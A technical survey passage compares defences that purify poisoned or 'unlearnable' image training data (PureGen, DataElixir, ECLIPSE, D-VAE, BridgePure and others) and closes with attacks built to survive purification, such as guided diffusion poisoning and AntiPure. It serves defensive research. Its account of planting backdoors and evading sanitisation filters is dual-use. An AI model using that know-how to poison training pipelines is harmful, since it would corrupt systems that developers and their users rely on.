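Bhat and colleagues compared PureGen with three defences that need no generative model. EPIC drops training images whose gradients are unlike those of the others. FRIENDS adds optimised noise of up to 16/255 to every image. The third defence applies ordinary JPEG compression.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. For gradient matching, success is the share of 100 target images that got the attacker's label. For Narcissus, it is the share of images from other classes that got the attacker's label when the pattern was added to them, averaged over ten target classes.

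| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Clean accuracy | Narcissus: success | Narcissus: worst class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.84% | 43.95% | 93.59% | 94.89% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.14% | 27.31% | 84.71% | 82.20% |
| FRIENDS | 1% | 91.16% | 8.32% | 71.76% | 91.01% |
| JPEG, setting 75 | 2% | 92.73% | 1.78% | 4.13% | 92.94% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.93% | 1.64% | 2.83% | 90.99% |
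| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 92.98% | 1.39% | 2.50% | 92.92% |

Both versions of PureGen nearly eliminate the attacks but lower clean accuracy by two to four points. A Narcissus success rate of 1.39% is little evidence of a backdoor, because a classifier that mislabels 7% of images would put about 0.8% of all images into any given wrong class through ordinary error.

JPEG does almost as well, though, and takes hardly any time, so on this evidence alone a developer would have little reason to train a generative model. PureGen has a clearer advantage on other datasets. On CINIC-10, Narcissus succeeded 62.06% of the time with no defence, 18.89% with JPEG, 7.73% with the energy-based model and 4.76% with the diffusion model. With JPEG, the attack still succeeded 92.12% of the time on one class. On TinyImageNet, with 0.25% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded on 26% of targets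 with no defence, 10% with JPEG, 2% with the energy-based model and none with the diffusion model. However, the diffusion model reduced clean accuracy from 65.20% to 50.50%, while the energy-based model reduced it only to 63.27%. The comparison is slightly unfair to JPEG, because the team reused the JPEG settings from CIFAR-10 on both datasets to save computing.

For Bullseye Polytope, the team fine-tuned a network on 500 images, 50 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 42% with EPIC, 8% with FRIENDS, and never with JPEG or either version of PureGen. On CIFAR-100, with an attacker who knew the network, the success rate was 98% with no defence, and clean accuracy was 70.09%. PureGen's energy-based model reduced success to 6% with 64.98% accuracy, its diffusion model to 9% with 54.53% accuracy, and JPEG to 8% with 50.42% accuracy.

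The attackers in these tests made their poisons without PureGen in mind. Poisons designed to get past a purifier are a harder test, as adaptive attacks were for DiffPure.

### Filtering, augmentation and other defences

EPIC's poor results are typical of filters. Geiping and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of their poisons were spread out like those of clean images, so filters did little better than guessing. Aghakhani and colleagues hid five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images. To stop the attack, a filter that discards images whose nearest neighbours have a different label had to remove 5% of the data, and one that discards images far from the centre of their class had to remove 10%. Most of the discarded images were clean. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, point out that advanced filters against backdoors rely on the assumption that a network learns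 the link between trigger and label more easily than the real features of the class, which they dispute.

Data augmentation is much less effective against poisons when the attacker prepares for it. Geiping and colleagues' poisons succeeded every time against classifiers trained without augmentation, but only 32.50% of the time against classifiers trained with random crops and flips. Using the same kind of random changes when making the poisons raised the success rate to 91.25%.

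Differentially private training limits how much any one image can influence the weights and adds noise to the gradients. In one set of experiments, using it to reduce the attack's success rate below 15% lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Adversarial training can also defend against poisons. Bhat and colleagues mention it but did not test it, so their results do not show how it compares with PureGen.

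### Stronger poisons and the cost of cleaning

PureGen is less effective when the attacker can alter more images or make larger changes. The next table gives Narcissus success rates on CIFAR-10. The combined method alternates ten Langevin steps with 50 diffusion steps, five times.

| Attack | No defence | Best defence without a generator | Energy-based | Diffusion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
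| 10% of images, 8/255 | 96.27% | 16.95% | 52.48% | 6.38% | 3.75% |
| 1% of images, 16/255 | 83.63% | 11.85% | 7.35% | 5.21% | 4.95% |
| 10% of images, 16/255 | 99.35% | 71.28% | 77.50% | 69.38% | 53.79% |

Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is an entire class, so when all of it is poisoned, the classifier has no unpoisoned examples of that class. Any pattern that survives cleaning may then be as useful for recognising the class as the real content. At 16/255, no method in the table keeps the attack's success rate below 50%. The figures for the combined method are probably a little optimistic, because Bhat and colleagues chose its settings after an extensive search that also used Narcissus.

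On a TPU v3, a Google machine-learning chip, cleaning CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model. Training one classifier took 3,690 seconds. The developer can reuse the cleaned dataset to train other classifiers, but training the generative model takes considerable extra computing.

### PureVQ-GAN: one pass through a codebook

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, a follow-up by much of the same team, avoid repeated sampling. Their encoder turns a 32-by-32 image into an 8-by-8 grid with a list of 256 numbers at each position. The model then replaces each list z with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 lists,

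e = arg min over e_k of ‖z − e_k‖,

and a decoder rebuilds the image from these entries. If a perturbation is too small to change which entry is nearest, it has no effect at all. If it does change the entry, the attacker still has little control over the result. Nine bits are enough to identify one of 512 entries, so the whole grid fits into 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the original image. A discriminator, as in a GAN, trains the decoder to produce sharp pictures. Without it the defence still worked, but the images were blurry and clean accuracy fell.

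With this method, the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks never succeeded, and clean accuracy was 92.80% and 91.43% respectively. Narcissus succeeded 1.64% of the time, with clean accuracy of 94.61%, about 0.3 points below the undefended classifier's. A codebook with 64 entries was enough to stop almost all attacks, and larger codebooks mainly improved image quality.

These results are hard to compare with PureGen's because Branch and colleagues also clean the test images. The low Narcissus figure could mean that the classifier has no backdoor, or that it has one but the cleaning removed the trigger from the test images.

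The reported image quality is also surprisingly high for pictures rebuilt from 72 bytes each. A signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels implies a typical error of only about 2.5/255 per colour value. The main model has 300 million weights and may have memorised some of its training images, but then it would probably reproduce some of the poisons too.

Branch and colleagues say the method is more than 50 times faster than iterative cleaning. This is plausible, since one pass replaces 150 Langevin steps that each require a gradient, but they do not publish timings.

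### DataElixir: finding the poisoned images first

Removing the trigger is not enough when the attacker has also changed the labels. A picture of a bird with a white square and the label "airplane" still has the wrong label after the square is gone. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, therefore look for the poisoned images and correct their labels as well:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset. If there is a backdoor, the classifier will learn it.
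2. Put every image through five rounds of adding and removing noise, with 150 denoising steps per round, and keep the last ten pictures from each round.
3. Label these 50 pictures with the classifier. When the trigger disappears, the label should switch from the attacker's class to the true one. An image is clean if the pictures keep its original label, poisoned if they agree on another, and suspicious if at least five have the second most common label.
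4. Find the attacker's target class. Flagged images with this label come from many different classes, so their new labels are unusually varied.
5. Replace each flagged image in the target class with one of its cleaned versions and give it a new label. For suspicious images, a second classifier, trained on the data already cleaned, helps to choose the label.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks, eight of them on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. The next table compares DataElixir with four defences that detect suspicious images without a generative model.

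| Defence | BadNets: success | BadNets: clean accuracy | Average success, 8 attacks | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 99.61% | 88.32% | 86.32% | 88.99% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.00% | 92.30% | 78.76% | 90.54% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.00% | 86.90% | 12.24% | 86.67% |
| DBD | 4.62% | 76.55% | 16.81% | 76.08% |
| DataElixir | 0.73% | 93.24% | 1.51% | 93.35% |

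Anti-backdoor learning, which detects poisons by their training loss, stopped the patch attack completely but left clean accuracy about six points lower than DataElixir did. DataElixir detected 97.92% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 1.27% of the clean ones. On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, it found no target class.

DataElixir depends on an image's label changing during cleaning. A gradient-matching poison is correctly labelled, such as a photo of a dog with the label "dog", so its label would probably stay the same and DataElixir would miss it. Zhou and colleagues did not test such poisons. DataElixir also needs 750 denoising steps per image, ten times as many as PureGen's diffusion version.

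### A student trained on variations

Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, replace the training pictures altogether. They first train a teacher classifier on the poisoned data. Versatile Diffusion, a public model, then generates one new picture with similar content for each training image, without using the label. After adjusting the colours to match the original, they train a student classifier on the new pictures with the loss

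L = ½ · L_teacher + ½ · L_label.

L_teacher penalises differences from the teacher's output, and L_label penalises differences from the original label. A poisoned image's original label is wrong, but if the new image no longer contains the trigger, the teacher should predict the true class and partly correct the label error.

The team tested two subsets of ImageNet, poisoning 10% of ImageNette (ten classes) and 1% of ImageNet-100 (100 classes). Three triggers were BadNets patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and two were faint patterns blended into the whole picture. The figures are attack success rates for a ResNet-101. "Augmented" means a student trained with the teacher on heavily augmented original pictures instead of generated ones.

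| Trigger | ImageNette: no defence | ImageNette: augmented | ImageNette: variations | ImageNet-100: no defence | ImageNet-100: variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 99.89% | 2.66% | 1.05% | 99.90% | 0.40% |
| White patch | 91.97% | 2.63% | 1.39% | 95.94% | 0.40% |
| Black patch | 95.70% | 63.68% | 1.50% | 94.40% | 0.67% |
| Blended noise | 96.89% | 94.35% | 3.11% | 91.05% | 4.04% |
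| Blended Hello Kitty picture | 85.36% | 68.00% | 18.80% | 79.98% | 84.34% |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point on ImageNette and by two to three points on ImageNet-100. Augmentation was much less effective against the blended triggers. Its low figures for two of the patches may also be misleading, because random shifts and rotations move a patch out of the corner where the attacker puts it at test time.

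The Hello Kitty trigger survived because the generated pictures often contained pink areas or flower shapes. The teacher seems to have passed the backdoor on to the student. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded only 1.90% of the time against a student trained without the teacher, but that student's clean accuracy was 53.52% instead of 72.24%. On ImageNette, attacks with bright patches also succeeded, 24.14% of the time with a red patch and 97.51% with a blue one, because the diffusion model tended to draw similar patches in the new pictures.

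### What the generator's training data must contain

PureGen's main results depend on the defender having a separate collection of clean images. Struppek and colleagues use a public diffusion model and did not test the effect of poisoning its training data. Zhou and colleagues assume the defender has a trustworthy diffusion model trained on the same or similar images. Their main CIFAR-10 results used a model trained on CIFAR-10, which gives the purifier an advantage because it has learned from clean versions of the poisoned images. Branch and colleagues make the weakest assumption and train their model on the same dataset they need to clean, with 1% of it poisoned. They describe this as PureGen's protocol, but PureGen's main results used separate data.

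The purifier's training images don't need to closely resemble the images it cleans. Bhat and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 with a public diffusion model trained on butterflies, and the Narcissus attack then succeeded only 1.65% of the time, with 87.79% clean accuracy. In tests with datasets such as food and flowers, the energy-based model lost less accuracy than the diffusion model. For DataElixir, Zhou and colleagues tried a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. Five attacks each succeeded less than 1.4% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 89% and 91%. The purifier therefore does not seem to need much knowledge of the classes. It may mostly correct fine texture, which would also explain why JPEG compression does so well.

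Poisoned training data is riskier for some generators than for others. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen's models on images carrying the Narcissus patterns for all ten classes, then used them to clean data poisoned with the same attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the attack's success rate stayed below 2% for both models. At 16/255, it rose from 8.73% to 17.73% for the energy-based model and reached 44.15% in the worst class. For the diffusion model, it fell from 4.61% to 2.90%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.31% to 83.74%.

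DataElixir failed in a similar test, in which its diffusion model was trained on data containing the BadNets patch. The patch attack then succeeded 99.76% of the time, probably because the model had learned to treat the patch as a normal part of a picture. DataElixir still detected 85.48% of the poisoned images, but the 700 or so it missed were evidently enough to create a backdoor. The same model successfully cleaned data poisoned by four other attacks, none of which succeeded more than 1.54% of the time afterward. Zhou and colleagues recommend training the diffusion model on data from several sources, so that its training data is less likely to contain the same trigger as the data it cleans. A developer who collects both datasets from the same websites would not have that protection.

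## Cleaning images that were made unlearnable

Someone who makes data unlearnable keeps the correct labels but perturbs every image, or every image of a class, usually by no more than 8/255, whereas a backdoor or targeted poison leaves most of the training set untouched. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, tested eight attacks that make data unlearnable on CIFAR-10 and found that they reduced accuracy from 94.57% to 15.69% on average.

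### How an easy pattern hides the content

A network can lower its training loss with any feature that predicts the label. If most photographs of cows show grass, it may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that unlearnable data works the same way. They trained a linear classifier on only the perturbations from five attacks, each labelled with the class of its image. The classifier fitted all the perturbations from four attacks and 91.5% from the fifth, but only 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

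The perturbation is therefore much easier to learn than the content. Once the network relies on the perturbation, the gradients are too small for it to learn much about the content, which is all it can use to classify ordinary test images.

Attackers make these patterns in several ways:

- Error-minimising noise (EM) is the original method of Huang and colleagues, who introduced unlearnable examples. They train a network for a few steps, then run PGD with the sign reversed, x ← Π(x − η · sign(∇ₓL)), so that the loss on each image goes down. They alternate between the two until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed images.
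- Linearly separable patterns (LSP) need no network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues draw random points around the corners of a hypercube, with one label for each corner, and turn them into faint blocks of colour. This takes seconds for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier attacks.
- Autoregressive patterns (AR) don't need a network either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, start with random noise along two edges and compute every further value as a weighted sum of its eight neighbours in a three-by-three window. Each class has its own weights. The result looks complicated, but a filter with the matching weights gives exactly zero everywhere on it, so a convolutional network can detect it easily.
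- SEP, from *Self-Ensemble Protection* (2022), uses adversarial examples computed on copies of one network saved at different points in its training. It reduced accuracy to 17.47% on average, where the best earlier method had left 45.10%.

Two related attacks are TAP and REM. TAP uses adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong class. REM, introduced in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), is a form of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training.

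*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that existing attacks assume the attacker can perturb every training image. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered to 86.85%. A classifier trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.30%, so the 40,000 perturbed images added just 2.5 points or so, but they did not prevent the classifier from learning from the clean images.

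### AVATAR, JPEG and greyscale

In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) cleaned training images by adding noise and then removing it, as in DiffPure, and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. They compared this method, AVATAR, with converting the images to greyscale and with JPEG compression. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training data | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
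|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 24.85% | 92.09% | 84.65% | 90.95% |
| TAP | 7.86% | 9.57% | 83.44% | 90.71% |
| REM | 20.50% | 75.84% | 83.66% | 88.49% |
| LSP | 10.82% | 57.13% | 69.03% | 85.69% |
| AR | 12.09% | 35.88% | 85.03% | 91.57% |
| Unperturbed | 94.50% | 92.89% | 84.99% | 90.16% |

Converting images to greyscale works very well against error-minimising noise (EM), which is largely in the colours, but hardly at all against TAP. JPEG compression is more consistent. After compression, accuracy on EM, TAP, REM and AR is within two points of accuracy on unperturbed images compressed the same way, so JPEG removes nearly all of the attack's effect, and most of the remaining loss comes from the compression. As with PureGen, the generative model's advantage over JPEG is mainly that it damages the images less.

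AVATAR's main results depend on a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10, and a trainer who already had those images would have little need to clean the perturbed ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore also tested diffusion models trained on other data. Training on CIFAR-10 images other than those being cleaned made no difference. A public model trained on small ImageNet images gave between 82.97% and 90.61% accuracy on six attacks, so a trainer may be able to download a suitable model. A model trained on TAP-perturbed images did much worse, with only 35.09% accuracy against TAP itself.

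### ECLIPSE: a small clean set

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, assume that the trainer has a few clean images and no existing diffusion model. For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 images, equal to 4% of the training set. The method has five steps:

1. Enlarge the clean set by adding four more copies of every image. Cropping, rotating or blending the images instead left the defence weak against some attacks, such as SEP.
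2. Train a diffusion model on the enlarged set from scratch, for 250,000 iterations.
3. Add noise to each perturbed training image, up to step 100 of the diffusion process, and use the model to remove it.
4. Turn each cleaned image grey with a probability of 40%, and add light random noise to all of them.
5. Train the classifier on the results with the original labels.

Wang, Hu and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of perturbed and clean images closer together, as Nie and colleagues had proved for evasion attacks. But broad, smooth patterns fade more slowly than fine ones. Enough noise to hide an LSP pattern would also destroy much of the picture, so step 4 deals with the part of the pattern that remains after a moderate amount of noise.

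The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. URP adds the same random noise to every image in a class, and EFP is another attack designed to resist adversarial training.

| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion step alone | ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 17.58% | 88.42% | 78.35% | 27.45% | 82.80% |
| TAP | 26.16% | 21.88% | 80.77% | 86.63% | 86.13% |
| REM | 27.34% | 65.29% | 81.54% | 35.74% | 82.72% |
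| SEP | 9.01% | 7.57% | 80.93% | 44.97% | 82.85% |
| EFP | 86.64% | 86.54% | 70.54% | 75.90% | 77.20% |
| URP | 16.80% | 60.64% | 81.27% | 86.86% | 86.98% |
| LSP | 24.48% | 65.89% | 79.55% | 39.93% | 84.58% |
| AR | 10.59% | 38.64% | 81.39% | 83.98% | 87.32% |
| Average | 27.33% | 54.36% | 79.29% | 60.18% | 83.82% |

ECLIPSE beats JPEG on every attack, by 4.5 points on average. It also reduces accuracy less when the data was never perturbed, which matters because a trainer often can't tell whether an image set has been tampered with. Accuracy on unperturbed data was 90.43% with ECLIPSE, 85.23% with JPEG and 94.95% with no processing. On ImageNet, however, the two methods are almost equal. A ResNet-18 averaged 62.1% with ECLIPSE and 61.9% with JPEG.

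Greyscale and light noise gave 70.48% on average without the diffusion model, which adds about 13 points. Used alone, the diffusion model does badly against EM, REM, SEP and LSP. Wang, Hu and colleagues list exactly the same figures for AVATAR as for their diffusion step alone, so their AVATAR figures seem to come from a purifier trained on 2,000 images, not the one Dolatabadi and colleagues built.

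Repeating the images also seems unlikely to help, because the training procedure draws images at random, and drawing from five copies of each image is the same as drawing from the originals. Average accuracy was 82.70% without the copies and 83.82% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. With 8% clean images instead of 4%, the average fell to 80.75%, mostly because of SEP.

### D-VAE: no clean set

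The variational autoencoder of Yu, Wang and colleagues, called D-VAE, trains only on the perturbed images. It relies on limiting how much information the autoencoder's code can carry. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ · max(KL, target).

Here x̂ is the rebuilt image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the codes and a standard normal distribution. A low target forces the autoencoder to discard some information, and a faint perturbation is a good candidate because omitting it adds little to the pixel error.

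Yu, Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on a simplified case with two classes. Let r be half the distance between the class centres in one feature, divided by the spread within each class. An effective perturbation needs a large r. They proved that the divergence for such a feature lies between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²), so it is at most 0.35 for r = 1 and at least 1.61 for r = 10. The features that make the best shortcuts therefore add a lot of divergence when they are kept in the code.

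The second term of the loss helps to recover the perturbation. The part missing from the rebuilt image, x − x̂, contains most of the perturbation along with some real detail. A second decoder is trained to predict this residue from the image's code and a vector learned for its class. Because the decoder has limited capacity, its prediction p̂ mainly captures what images of the same class have in common, and p̂ serves as an estimate of the perturbation.

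Cleaning takes two rounds. In the first, a strict target removes a lot from the rebuilt image, and the trainer subtracts the estimated perturbation p̂ from the original. In the second, a new D-VAE with a looser target trains on the resulting images. The trainer subtracts its estimate too, then passes the images through the autoencoder once more and keeps the rebuilt versions. Leaving out this last pass reduced average accuracy from 90.01% to 40.12%, while leaving out the first round reduced it to 80.52%.

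In the same tests, average accuracy over eight attacks was 38.29% with greyscale conversion, 82.64% with JPEG compression and 84.67% with AVATAR. D-VAE's lead was largest against an attack that changes one pixel per image as much as possible, where it reached 88.95% and AVATAR 71.62%. On unperturbed data, accuracy with D-VAE was 93.29%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, tested both generative methods on nine attacks and found a smaller gap between them. In their results, AVATAR averages 89.2% and D-VAE 87.9%, with D-VAE doing worse on REM and TAP. D-VAE's clearer advantage is that it needs no clean images.

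### Why cleaning works better here

As with targeted poisons and backdoors, the attacker has to finish altering the images before the trainer chooses how to clean them. With unlearnable images, the trainer can also use a few clean test images to check whether the cleaning worked, and try another method if it did not.

Targeted poisons and backdoors can still work if cleaning leaves small traces of them, because the attacker wants only one mistake or one hidden rule. Unlearnable data has to keep the network from learning the content of the whole training set, so cleaning doesn't have to remove the added pattern completely. It only has to ensure that the pattern is no longer much easier to use for predicting the label than the image content. The pattern is effective because it is simple, which also makes it easier to compress away or estimate.

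These defences still lose some accuracy, especially with more classes. On CIFAR-100, D-VAE lowered accuracy on unperturbed data from 77.61% to 70.72%, and averaged 66.20% on perturbed data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AVATAR reached only 39.79% accuracy against REM, compared with 80.05% for ordinary training on clean images. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that ECLIPSE is less effective against attacks that filter the whole image without limiting the size of the change.

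### Sabotage or protection

Wang, Hu and colleagues write from the point of view of a company that collects training images from the web and finds that someone has sabotaged them. Huang and colleagues considered people who alter their own images to protect them from such a company. In one experiment, 50 people in a face collection perturbed their photographs before a company could train on them. The resulting system recognised 16% of clean photographs of these people, compared with 86% of those of the other 10,525 people.

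Cleaning can remove that protection. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 people whose images were protected and a diffusion model trained on a separate collection of celebrity faces. AVATAR restored recognition for three of four kinds of perturbation. The exception was LSP, whose patches were visible enough to spoil the pictures.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that owners can't avoid a trade-off between protection and image quality, because a larger perturbation takes more noise to remove but also does more harm to the photograph. Their theorem bounds the average distance between the cleaned image and the original. The bound doesn't rule out a faint pattern surviving, since unlearnable images are themselves very close to the originals. In practice, owners also can't update a photograph that is already online when a better cleaning method appears.

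Yu, Wang and colleagues found that D-VAE can also help the data owner make more images unlearnable. After training on error-minimising noise from 1% of CIFAR-10, it produced perturbations for the other 99%, and a classifier trained on the whole set reached only 10.09% accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent cleaning result uses public protection tools. Wang, Lu and colleagues (revised May 2025) assume that the trainer has some unprotected images of the same kind and can run them through the owner's tool to get pairs of images before and after protection. They train a diffusion model, BridgePure, on these pairs. Its reverse process starts from the protected image instead of a noisy one and leads back to the original.

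With 4,000 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 92.91% and 93.93% for all nine attacks, compared with 94.01% for untouched data. With 500 pairs, accuracy was above 93% for seven of the nine. On a set of 100 faces, 500 pairs raised accuracy against error-minimising noise from 1.72% to 87.80%, practically the same as with unprotected images. The CIFAR-10 figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of four settings for each attack. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services should check who owns an image before processing it.

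Newer perturbations are meant to withstand adversarial training or the use of pretrained networks. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training, 21.5% lower than on the original images. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that unlearnable examples are less effective when the trainer starts from a pretrained network, which already has useful features and depends less on the shortcut. Its method, BAIT, ties each perturbation to a wrong label, starting with classes easily confused with the true one and moving to very different ones.

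*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation over coarse and fine patterns. When it protected only some classes, accuracy fell to nearly zero on those classes and was largely unaffected on the others. *DiffUE* (2026) changes an image's meaning-level code in a diffusion autoencoder instead of its pixels, to make the change harder to remove.

The size of the collection to be cleaned may protect image owners more than any of these designs. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds that generative cleaning restores images well but is hard to use on very large collections because it needs extra data and complex models. JPEG compression does not have this problem, and on ImageNet it came within a point of ECLIPSE.

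## What poisoners can do against cleaning

Test-time purifiers looked strong until attackers computed gradients through them. Tests of training-data cleaning have mostly used poisons from attackers who did not know about the purifier. A poisoner who knew about it could design images to get past it, although this is harder than the equivalent test-time attack.

### Moving first

An evader attacks a finished classifier and can measure how well each altered image works. A poisoner has to influence a classifier that does not exist yet. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues write the poisoner's problem as

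min over δ of A(θ*), where θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

A is low when the trained classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants, and δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker doesn't control. Evaluating one set of poisons exactly would take a full training run, so attackers use approximations such as gradient matching on a substitute network. With cleaning, the attacker also has to guess which purifier the developer will use, for how many steps, and with what random noise.

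The defender acts after the poisoner and can also keep the choice of purifier secret. A poisoner who fails may get no feedback and has to wait until the developer collects data again to try again.

But poisoned images have a combined effect, so they don't all have to survive cleaning. In one test, the 700 or so that DataElixir missed were enough to create a backdoor. The effect of successful poisoning also lasts as long as the classifier is in use.

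### What happened to data filters

Defenders were filtering training data long before they tried cleaning it with generative models. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied filters that discard unusual examples, judged by their nearest neighbours, their training loss or a singular-value decomposition of the data. They found that common filters stopped all the existing attacks they tested, but those attacks were not designed to evade filters.

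The team then designed three attacks to get past the filters. They placed the poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated, and constrained the optimisation to examples that would pass the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

These were linear classifiers trained on text, and the filters removed whole examples instead of altering pixels, so the result does not carry over directly to PureGen or ECLIPSE. It is still a reason to distrust a defence's success against attackers who ignored it, as with PixelDefend and DiffPure.

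### Poisons that look natural to the generator

A purifier moves unlikely images towards likely ones, so it has little to correct in a poison that its generative model already considers likely. Guided Diffusion Poisoning, the attack of Souri and colleagues, comes close to this by having a diffusion model draw the pictures:

1. Generate images of the class to be poisoned, such as dogs. At each denoising step, estimate the finished picture x̂₀ and adjust the noise estimate to ε_θ(x(t), t) + s(t) · ∇ℓ(x̂₀). The loss ℓ combines a classifier's loss for "dog" with a small amount of gradient-matching loss.
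2. Use these pictures as the starting point for an existing attack, such as Witches' Brew, which adds a perturbation of up to 16/255.
3. Keep the poisons with the lowest poisoning loss and swap them for clean images of the same class.

The gradient-matching loss has to be weak in the first step, or the picture might stop looking like a dog. Annotators labelled 96.8% of the generated CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93% of real ones. But the generated pictures pick up colours from the photograph that the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel, so some of the poison may lie in visible content, which a purifier is meant to preserve.

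The next table gives success rates with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacker knew the design of the victim's network but not its weights.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Best earlier attack tested | Guided Diffusion Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 | 20% | 80% |
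| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13.44% | 35.28% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 3.50% | 14.00% |

The targeted figures are rough because they average over only ten pairs of target image and poison class. The attack weakened when the attacker guessed the wrong network. With 50 CIFAR-10 poisons made for a ResNet-18, targeted attacks on a ResNet-34 succeeded 37.50% of the time.

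Souri and colleagues tested seven defences against 50 CIFAR-10 poisons. Targeted attacks still succeeded 50% of the time against both spectral signatures, a filter that discards images with unusual internal features, and differentially private training. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, reduced success to 40%. Backdoor success ranged from 16.21% with spectral signatures to 47.71% with Neural Cleanse, which had no effect. Souri and colleagues describe all seven defences as breached, although spectral signatures removed about two-thirds of the backdoor's success. They also tuned the defences to keep accuracy on clean images high, and stricter settings can stop more poisons.

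None of the seven uses a generative model to clean the images, so these tests don't show whether PureGen or DataElixir would stop the attack. A purifier would probably change the generated pictures very little. Zhou and colleagues even cleaned CIFAR-10 with the same kind of diffusion model, trained on the same dataset, that Souri and colleagues used to make poisons. But the attack depends heavily on its second step, which adds an ordinary perturbation of the kind purifiers are good at removing. With 50 poisons, targeted success fell from 70% at a perturbation size of 16/255 to 40% at 12/255 and 10% at 8/255. Souri and colleagues did not test the generated pictures without a perturbation, so their results don't show how much of the poisoning effect comes from natural-looking content.

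An attack that needs fewer poisoned images could also survive cleaning more easily. If an attacker placed 500 of them and cleaning removed nine in ten, 50 would remain.

### Perturbations made to survive purification

A poisoner can also start from a real photograph and look for a change that the purifier won't remove. The clearest attempt targets image generators rather than classifiers. People who fear deepfakes can add faint noise to their photographs so that a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on them produces distorted pictures. Purification removes much of this protection. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes AntiPure, a perturbation meant to survive purification.

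The direct approach would be to maximise the fine-tuning loss on the purified image. Yang and colleagues considered this too expensive, because the gradients would have to pass through many denoising steps as well as Stable Diffusion itself. They also considered looking for a perturbation that the purifier leaves unchanged. But the purifier's random outputs for an image varied far more than the clean and attacked images differed from each other, so they doubted that an attacker could control the output precisely enough. They chose the opposite goal,

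max over δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η, of ‖Pure(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖,

which makes the purifier itself damage the picture.

This was still harder than attacking Stable Diffusion, which first compresses each image with an encoder that is easy to attack. A purifier that works directly on pixels has no such encoder. The purifier's weights also stay fixed, so the protected images cannot corrupt them. Finally, purification starts from an image with only moderate noise, in which the broad shapes are already settled, so the attacker can affect little more than fine texture.

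AntiPure targets fine detail in each small patch of the purifier's predicted image. It also makes the purifier less sensitive to the noise level it is given as input, so its denoising is less well suited to each step. Yang and colleagues report that AntiPure distorted the pictures generated after purification and fine-tuning more than earlier protections did, while changing the original photographs less visibly.

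*Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports more favourable results for purifiers. It proposes pixel-based diffusion models as a general way to remove protective perturbations, using DeepFloyd IF, a model trained on 1.2 billion captioned images. After cleaning, the images no longer disrupted the diffusion models that the perturbations were meant to fool. The paper predates AntiPure, so it does not show whether a strong pixel-based model would also remove that newer perturbation.

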